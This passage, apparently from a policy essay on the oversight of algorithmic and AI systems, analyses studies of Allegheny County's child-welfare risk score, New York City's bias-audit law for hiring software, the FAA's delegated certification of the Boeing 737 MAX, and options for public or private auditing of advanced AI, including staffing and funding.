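For more than a year after the launch, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Database queries returned zeros in place of information such as a family's history with the agency. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used it as a natural experiment. They calculated the correct scores and checked whether staff had followed the score on the screen or acted as if they knew it was wrong. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the launch.

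Staff took the tool into account. The office investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after the launch, but it chose different ones. Among reports whose recalculated score qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Staff also used their own judgment. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the others. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range, which supports the staff's choices.

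Staff overturned wrong labels more often than right ones, which is the minimum for review to be useful, but they still investigated more than half of the families whom the tool had labelled by mistake. "Wrong" here means only that the displayed score differed from the one the model would have produced with correct data. Even with correct data, the model could be mistaken about a child. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the fault seldom tested how staff would react to an absurd score.

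De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that experience helped, because these screeners had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, but they are unsure whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) gives some reason for doubt. It found that less experienced screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without the tool. Matching the scores more closely isn't necessarily worse judgment, but after ten years of use and high staff turnover, results from 2017 may not apply to the people who answer the calls today.

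### Racial disparity with and without the staff

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares staff decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of letting the tool decide alone, with every child who scored 15 or more being investigated. Under that policy, 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points.

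Shortly before the paper appeared, the county told the researchers that their data contained errors, and sent them a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, reran everything:

| Share of children investigated (corrected data) | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
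| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held in the corrected data, but another one reversed. The tool alone was more accurate than the staff in the original data (51.0 versus 46.5 percent) but less accurate in the corrected data (48.4 versus 50.4 percent). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which was better. Accuracy is also hard to define, because the measure counts a decision to investigate as correct if the authorities later remove the child or somebody reports the family again, and an investigation can itself make removal more likely.

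The corrected figures also weaken the comparison with the tool alone. Cheng and colleagues chose the cut-off of 15 partly because it would lead to about as many investigations as staff carried out. With the corrected figures, it would lead to many more, which could account for some of the tool's larger gap. But in the original data, staff had the smaller gap at every cut-off the researchers tried.

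Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out how staff narrowed the gap. Many said that the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services, which is more common among Black families, and that it did not properly consider the allegation itself. One screener wanted to close a report with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so visiting the family would achieve nothing. Some staff consciously corrected for racial bias in who gets reported, while others said they never considered race. The interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, when staff were using a newer version of the tool.

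Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the tool instead. They compared 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 and found that its introduction reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, or 31 percent. Among reports with the highest scores, which are investigated by default, the gap fell by 6 points. Two of the researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool under contract and still work with the county, so they have an interest in the result. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the reduction among high-risk reports lasted.

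These findings conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared staff using the tool with the tool alone, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff using the tool with staff working without it. Staff using the tool may well do better than either staff or the tool alone. But the first study gives a reason to protect staff discretion, and the second gives a reason to limit it with a strong default.

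### What differed between the two agencies

Allegheny's screeners had much better epistemic access, one of the conditions for effective oversight, than Polish counsellors did. The screeners had information that the score left out. They heard the allegation, could look up the family's records, and could still see the correct history when the fault had removed it from the score. A Polish counsellor had the same registration data as the software, plus whatever came up in a few minutes of conversation.

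The agencies also used supervision differently. In Poland, counsellors attracted attention when they disagreed with the computer. In Allegheny County, a supervisor reviewed every report, so screeners had to defend their decisions even when they agreed with the score. Screeners also made their own recommendation before running the tool. Only the mandatory label favoured one decision, by requiring a supervisor to document reasons for not investigating.

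No figure for Allegheny County is directly comparable to Poland's 234 people per counsellor. But screening in Allegheny County included steps that could not be done in a four-minute interview. Cheng and colleagues saw screeners search databases and discuss doubtful cases with coworkers, and supervisors could send somebody to visit a family if information was missing.

Allegheny County gave outside researchers its records and let them watch staff at work. Without that access, no one would know how staff reacted to the fault, and the county could not have corrected the researchers' data. But the arrangement depends on the county's goodwill, and another agency could refuse, as Poland's ministry did for two years. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), point out that when access is restricted, it is often unknown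 whether a model uses reliable data or applies its statistics correctly.

The agencies differed in all these ways at once, so the comparison cannot show which one mattered most.

### What an override rate can show

Poland's rate of 0.58 percent and Allegheny's much higher rate are not directly comparable, because the Polish figure covers all profiles, while the usual Allegheny figure covers only families with the mandatory label. The gap therefore doesn't show that oversight failed in Poland and worked in Allegheny. The Allegheny figure also varies between studies. De-Arteaga and colleagues' results imply that staff declined to investigate 34 percent of labelled reports, whereas Cheng and colleagues, who used a different period and recalculated scores, put the figure at 21 percent of labelled children.

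More importantly, a low rate is exactly what a good system should produce. If only 0.6 percent of Polish profiles were wrong, counsellors who changed 0.58 percent could have corrected nearly all the errors. What the rate does provide is a ceiling:

share of errors corrected ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

By overriding profiles, counsellors corrected at most 58 percent of the errors if 1 percent of profiles were wrong, and at most 5.8 percent if 10 percent were wrong. The override rate therefore reflects badly on their oversight only if the system made many mistakes, and nobody measured how many it made.

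The length of the interviews, caseworkers' fear of their supervisors, the lack of any appeal and the audit office's findings are good reasons to think that oversight in Poland was mostly nominal. The override rate is not, since even a rate of 5 percent would not have been much more reassuring under the same conditions.

To settle the question, the ministry would have needed a second counsellor to interview a random sample of people at length, without seeing the first result. It could then have compared the two results to estimate how many profiles were wrong and how many of those the first counsellor had caught. The ministry would also have needed a record of each answer the counsellor entered or changed before the final score, to see where counsellors had steered the score without recording an override.

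Even then, two counsellors could agree on a profile that did not help the person. Employment records alone would not show this, because people in Profile III received little help and might have stayed unemployed for that reason, making the score look correct. A fairer test would randomly assign people near the boundary between two profiles to one or the other and compare how many in each found work.

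Child welfare offices cannot ethically leave children in danger for an experiment, but they can vary who sees the risk score. *Better Together?* (2025) reports such a field experiment at another child protection agency. Access to the score reduced unwarranted racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, and according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, it also reduced hospitalizations for child injuries. The result on race may not carry over to Allegheny County, where about half of the reports involved Black children, because only 4 percent of the children in the other system were Black. The hospital records are the more useful part of the design because they show whether children were hurt, regardless of whether staff agreed with the score.

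## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Private employers seldom let outside researchers study the software that ranks their job applicants, as Allegheny County did with its risk score, so New York City passed a law requiring employers to have the software audited and publish the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

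### What employers must do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people, if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. A program that ranks CVs can qualify, but a spreadsheet or a spam filter doesn't. An employer may use such a tool only if:

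- an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year;
- the employer's website shows a summary of the results;
- candidates who live in the city have had at least ten business days' notice that the tool will assess them, and on which characteristics.

The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bars auditors who helped to develop, sell or use the tool, or who work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. It also requires the published summary to include the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

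The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day.

The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit shows a large gap between Black and white applicants has complied once it publishes the figures, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

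### Calculating the impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Auditing the Audits*. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. This is the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which US federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 does not require anyone to meet this threshold.

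The auditor makes the same calculation for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Some groups are tiny. In one of DCWP's worked examples, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which avoids such noise but often leaves the smallest groups without a ratio.

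Many tools give each applicant a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer uses a much higher cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

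Missing data can matter even more. Suppose that in the first example another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women whom the software rejected, its selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150 and their impact ratio would be 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues did this kind of calculation for the 116 audits they could find, which were in 44 published reports. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. In the worst case, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the rest, the share would have been 28 percent.

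Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the rule allows when an employer has too little data of its own. At least one auditor used randomly generated scores, which will make a tool look fair regardless of how it treats real applicants.

Of the published audits, 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is weaker evidence of discrimination than it sounds, because a full audit can contain more than 20 ratios, some for very small groups.

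### How an employer can decide that the law does not apply

Under the department's rule, software "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The employer judges for itself whether its software meets this definition and doesn't have to report its answer to anyone.

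Two companies could therefore buy the same program and have different obligations. A company that gives the software's score a weight of 40 percent and interviews and experience 30 percent each needs an audit, but one that weights all three equally does not. The second company's recruiters might still follow the score almost every time, and nobody outside would know. The department's first draft would also have covered software used to "modify" a human conclusion, but the final version dropped that word. Gerchick and colleagues cite research finding that industry lobbying shaped the definition.

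Wright and colleagues tried to measure employers' compliance from the outside. About five months after enforcement began, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent).

These figures do not show that the other 95 percent broke the law. An employer without a report might not use hiring software, might have decided that the law does not cover its use, or might have posted the report somewhere the students did not look. But it might also never have heard of the law, be using the tool while still looking for an auditor, or have seen the results and kept them private. A missing notice is even harder to interpret, because employers may send notices by email or post. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm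 that an employer complied but not that it failed to comply.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish poor results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fines. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results. In Wright and colleagues' sample, 96 percent of the ratios were above 0.8, which could mean that most hiring software treats groups similarly or that employers with worse ratios did not publish them.

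Most employers rent their hiring software from vendors, and the law places no direct obligations on those vendors. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically sees the system's training data or inner workings. An auditor can calculate the ratios from applicants' results but may be unable to explain a bad one.

### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

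The department had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council only that the number was not significant. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints in two years. That figure is uncertain because Timko and Schmidt's fuller account of the audit, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, refers to "many" unresolved complaints.

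The state's auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public hotline. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation. The department had not studied why it received so few complaints, and its website gave no specific instructions for filing a complaint about hiring software.

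The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits, identified from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies published the results.

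The 17 were potential violations, and one company could have had several, so the finding does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. It is still the best evidence in the case, because both teams looked at the same companies, so the difference cannot be due to access. These companies should also have been the easy ones, since they had at least published something. The comparison does not show how many violations there were among employers that had published nothing.

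A lack of expertise and money is part of the explanation. Mayuga told the council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous mayor's administration had provided no new resources for the law. But the city had technical staff in its Office of Technology and Innovation, which had advised the department on writing the rules. The Comptroller found that the department did not consult that office, or use its own enforcement workbook, when it reviewed the 32 companies, and a larger budget would not by itself have fixed those failures.

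### Why complaints reveal so little

Enforcement by complaint works when the person harmed can see the violation. In 2022 the department proposed penalties for hiring software in the same document as penalties for cinemas that fail to show captions and restaurants that sell foie gras. Anyone in the cinema can see that a film has no captions. A rejected applicant usually sees a short email, and cannot tell whether a person or a program made the decision. (The proposed fine for a first violation was $375 for the hiring software and $1,500 for the foie gras.)

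The notice to candidates should solve this problem, but if an employer breaks the law by not sending one, its applicants don't learn that they have a reason to complain. Even an applicant who knows about the software would have to find out how much weight the employer gave its score, and the company holds that information.

Complaints that people did make faced further obstacles. If 100 applicants had called the hotline about real violations and it had handled them like the test calls, 25 complaints would have reached the department. The department would then have acted on one or two if it recognized violations as rarely as it did among the 32 companies, where it found one and the auditors found at least 17. This illustration is rough, because the auditors probably made few test calls and reading a published audit differs from investigating a complaint. It also omits the largest group of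 missed complaints, those from applicants who never knew there was anything to report.

In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That may be true, but a low number of complaints is weak evidence for it, just as the low override rate in Poland's job centres was weak evidence that the profiles were accurate.

Staff could instead look for violations without waiting for a complaint. They could check job advertisements for notices, read every published audit, ask employers to demonstrate their software, and follow up cases from federal agencies. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively or demand documents, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. Both could be partly right, because staff need no special powers to read a public website, but an employer that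 has published nothing may refuse to answer their questions. The city can go to court to correct a violation, though it would first need some evidence of one.

The audits are also hard to find because they are scattered. The department keeps no public collection of them, so Gerchick and five colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months searching. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the record. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring employers to send every audit to the department, which would publish them in one place. This would make it much easier to check the employers that publish audits, but it would not reveal those that had decided the law did not apply to them. To find those, the department would need a way to examine how employers use their software, even when they have filed no audit.

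### The department's reply and the changes in 2026

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better records, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and more help from the Office of Technology and Innovation. But it cited limited resources and declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations beyond complaints, or to fully pursue the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The accepted changes should help the department handle complaints better, but it declined the ones most likely to uncover violations that nobody had complained about.

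WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities, and that it now has a Research and Analytics Division. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in a speech in autumn 2026, Levine set out a strategy for AI that emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

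It is less clear how much of this will reach hiring software. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the new division helped recover $131.5 million for food delivery workers and plans to strengthen enforcement of wage and hour rules. This experience with data-heavy investigations is useful, but delivery workers know which company paid them and roughly how much, while job applicants may not know that software assessed them. The new analysts could start inexpensively by re-examining the 32 companies and publishing what they find.

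## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had decades of expertise, unlike New York's consumer department, which had to oversee software it had never claimed to understand. The FAA could also keep a new aircraft out of service until it was satisfied. In March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the latest version of a 1967 design. By then, Boeing's own employees were doing most of the checking. Two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

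### How manufacturers certify their own aircraft

In delegated oversight, a regulator lets the regulated company, or a body the company pays, carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done this for more than 50 years. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, describes the current system, which dates from 2005. The FAA authorizes a manufacturer to set up a unit of its own employees, called "authorized representatives", who inspect and test a design to decide whether it meets FAA rules. The FAA is supposed to check novel and safety-critical items itself, review the unit's work according to risk, and then issue the certificate.

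Aviation authorities around the world rely on manufacturers' engineers to help certify aircraft because those engineers know the aircraft better than any official could. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Delegation on a large scale can evidently coexist with very safe flying, since US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

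The 2005 reform changed whom the representatives answered to. Previously, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who each dealt regularly with an FAA contact. Under the new system, Boeing appointed them and its managers passed information to the FAA, partly so that fewer questions would reach the agency's experts. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that the earlier appointees knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

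### About 45 people overseeing 1,500

Boeing had about 1,500 authorized representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff according to an international review in 2019, and 42 according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general (OIG, 2020). Both figures cover every Boeing airliner programme, so they don't show how many people worked on the MAX. The international review gives a better idea, as it counted 24 engineers, only six of them senior, and two technical staff for each programme, some of them new to the work.

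The FAA also delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks (32 percent). By November 2016, four months before certification, Boeing had 79 of 91 (87 percent). The tasks the FAA handed over included safety documents for the flight-control software that later contributed to both crashes.

More engineers would have helped, but the FAA also made poor use of the ones it had. In 2015 the inspector general found that their oversight often identified paperwork errors instead of serious hazards. FAA managers also overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing at least twice, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787.

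### How Boeing understated the risk of MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the aircraft was flying normally.

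People at Boeing, including some authorized representatives, knew about parts of this danger years before the crashes:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Four representatives learned of the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
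- In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed.
- In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could set MCAS off, and in 2016 a representative questioned what would happen if it activated repeatedly. Boeing dealt with both concerns internally.
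- In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, the FAA granted Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

Boeing disputes the committee's account of the 2013 meeting, saying that its staff simply agreed to keep the name MCAS. But the meeting's record shows that they meant to use the name internally and describe the system differently outside the company.

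Much of this broke no rules, because representatives had no specific duty to report such concerns or test results to the FAA. In its second report, in 2021, the Department of Transportation OIG concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Under delegation, the representatives had the access and expertise to recognize the danger, but the authority to stop the aircraft remained with the FAA.

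It is less certain that the FAA would have caught the flaw if it had kept the work. The international reviewers thought that technical staff who knew the details would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower other flight controls. Experts told a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft, instead of a new version of an old one, would not have made it safer. Both views can be right, because a more demanding procedure helps little if the manufacturer still describes the most dangerous system as a minor addition.

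### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and the crew landed safely. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and after 13 minutes the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

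On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Another sensor had given false readings, and MCAS had activated four times. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

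Delegation was only one cause. Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model, and its engineers assumed that pilots could handle the failure of a system most pilots had never heard of. But somebody outside the company should have questioned that assumption during the FAA's certification.

### What changed after the crashes

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, which would cover MCAS. Boeing can no longer appoint authorized representatives without the FAA's approval, and the law allows larger fines for pressuring them. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports a $1.21 million settlement of two cases of alleged pressure. Boeing's gross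 profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, so the threat of losing delegated powers probably deters it more than a fine of that size would.

The law could not quickly provide independence or experienced staff. In 2021 the inspector general found that FAA engineers were still struggling to combine certification with oversight, and that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests took place after the crashes, when scrutiny should have been highest. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but two are still listed as open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to old designs.

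In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. The FAA had taken over this work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The certificates confirm that a finished aircraft is fit to fly and matches its approved design, so the checks behind them would not reveal a flaw in the design itself.

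### When should a public body do the auditing?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares aircraft certification with eight other kinds of audit to work out who should audit advanced AI. The cases range from medical software and nuclear cybersecurity to company accounts and radio devices. All are American except the EU's audits of large online platforms.

The researchers rated each industry low, medium or high on seven factors. Where no direct measure existed, they used rough substitutes, such as salaries for the scarcity of the necessary skills and Google News results for public concern. They then compared the ratings with the share of auditing done by public bodies. Public bodies were more involved where a few companies dominated the market and where the audits were more "critical", meaning that the risks were severe or uncertain, the companies' claims were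 expensive to verify, or the information was sensitive.

From this the study derives three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is highly critical, the auditor should be a public body or somebody a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose independence and resources fit the answers.

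For AI, the study recommends that public bodies be directly involved in tests that concern critical risks such as national security and need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's management procedures, most of its security, and its models' scores on standard benchmarks, which require only sending a model questions and reading its answers.

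The logic is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Stein and colleagues describe who does the auditing in each industry but do not measure whether the audits work. They assume that an arrangement suited to an industry's conditions will be effective. This assumption matters in aviation, which they class as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved in developing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. They suggest a loosely similar model for the most sensitive AI tests. But their classification describes the FAA's formal responsibilities better than it describes the certification of the MAX, for which Boeing carried out 79 of 91 tasks.

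### How many people an AI safety institute would need

The study estimates that a public body auditing advanced AI in a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of staff. One of its methods is to divide the number of auditing staff at other American regulators by the revenue of the industries they oversee, then apply that ratio to the American AI industry, which it valued at $25 billion in 2024.

| What the public body oversees | Auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Equivalent for a $25 billion AI industry |
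|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | 0.19 | 5 |
| Radio devices | 8 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.54 | 164 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 11 | 13.58 | 340 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.92 | 723 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 66.67 | 1,667 |

The figures vary enormously, and the highest is based on 36 people and a guess at the size of a small market. Many of the staff counts are estimates that divide an office's employees equally among its tasks. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much auditing is needed, because a model doesn't need twice as many tests when its sales double. The aviation figure can also be misleading, because the agency had more than 1,800 people in these roles but only about 45 in the office overseeing its largest manufacturer.

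The study's other method adds up the work needed to evaluate a single model. If the risks are high, the study estimates that expert attacks on the model, tests for dangerous behaviour, studies of how people use it, and studies of its wider effects on society would each take 10 to 100 person-months, or 40 to 400 in total. A body that did all four for 12 models or major updates a year would need 40 to 400 people, plus others to judge the results. This method is more informative than the comparison by revenue because it depends on the number of models and the depth of testing, but a tenfold range is hard to budget for.

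Stein and colleagues cite average pay of $150,000 to $182,000 for a deep learning engineer but do not estimate a budget. At that rate, salaries for 300 engineers would total $45 million to $55 million a year. Computing power, secure facilities and benefits would be extra, and a safety institute would have to pay more to attract people from frontier companies.

### The case for private auditors and regulatory markets

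Private auditors can hire quickly, specialize and serve several clients, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. A government that insisted on doing every test itself might test slowly or not at all. Government employees can also lack independence, as when FAA managers overruled their own specialists.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) takes the private model furthest. It proposes that the government set the outcomes regulation must achieve and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that fail. Two years earlier, Clark, of Anthropic, had argued for building measurement inside government.

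This would improve on Boeing's arrangement in one respect, since the person checking the product would no longer work for the company that built it. But a company free to choose its regulator may choose a lenient one. The government can prevent this only if it can tell a lenient regulator from an efficient one. That is feasible for frequent, measurable harms, such as errors in loan decisions. For rare disasters, a lenient regulator and an excellent one could have identical records for years, and the government would have to test models itself to tell them apart.

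The case for public auditing is therefore strongest where failures are rare and severe. Public bodies can obtain security clearances and legal rights of access, and they don't lose a client when they report bad news. They also learn by doing the work. An agency that only reads other people's audits will find it hard to keep engineers who can judge them. The FAA's reviewers worried that its staff had become too distant from the MAX to assess it. A sensible compromise is to have private auditors run most tests, while public staff repeat some of them and carry out the most sensitive ones from start to finish.

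### Who should pay the auditor

When the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, as in New York's hiring audits, the fee rises with demand and the taxpayer pays nothing. But the auditor has a reason to please the client so that it will be hired again.

An industry levy breaks that link if all companies pay into a common fund and a public body chooses the auditors. The US board that oversees company auditors collects a support fee that the Securities and Exchange Commission approves. In AI, a few developers would provide most of the money, so they could press for a lower levy or threaten to move elsewhere. A rate fixed in law for several years would reduce that pressure.

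Tax funding gives the industry the least direct influence, but it makes the auditor dependent on legislators who may prefer to spend the money elsewhere. New York's department had to enforce a new law without new resources. Taxpayers also pay for a risk that companies create.

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from outside AI. In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Stein and colleagues cite, Duflo and colleagues (2013) changed how factories' pollution auditors were hired. Some factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Others received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose readings were sometimes rechecked by someone else. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories reduced pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement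 was due to the change in payment alone.

Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. One way to follow that advice would be to fund a permanent core of experts through taxes and individual audits through a levy. The institution could then keep its engineers in a year with few new models.

### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

Aviation regulators know much better than AI evaluators what to look for. The study counted 338 published international aerospace standards and only 28 more under development, while European AI standards were largely still under discussion. An FAA engineer who had known about MCAS could have asked how it behaved when a sensor failed. An AI evaluator often has no agreed list of failures to ask about, and a general-purpose model has far more uses than an aircraft.

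The FAA also had powers that most AI bodies lack. No airline could fly the MAX in the United States without FAA certification, and the agency could ground every MAX after a crash. A government that needs a company's permission to test a model has no comparable authority to delegate. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), nobody can recall all the copies.

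AI products also change faster than aircraft. Boeing spent more than five years developing the MAX, and the design then stayed in service long enough for investigators to study it. AI companies release new models several times a year, so a regulator that took as long as the FAA would often be certifying models that had already been replaced. This makes some delegation harder to avoid in AI, even though there is less agreement on what the delegated staff should check.

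The FAA had stopped closely following work it once understood, but it could take some of that work back after the crashes. Most AI regulators have never had the equivalent expertise, so if they begin by delegating, they may have nobody who can tell when delegation should end.

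## The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. A company can release a model without the Office's approval, whereas Boeing needed the FAA's approval for the 737 MAX. But since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand access to a model, order changes to it and take it off the EU market. The unit that would have to test the model has about 40 people.

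### What the Office can do to a provider

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training, as OPI, Greece's copyright organization, explains. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and that the Commission can add other models. Systemic risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

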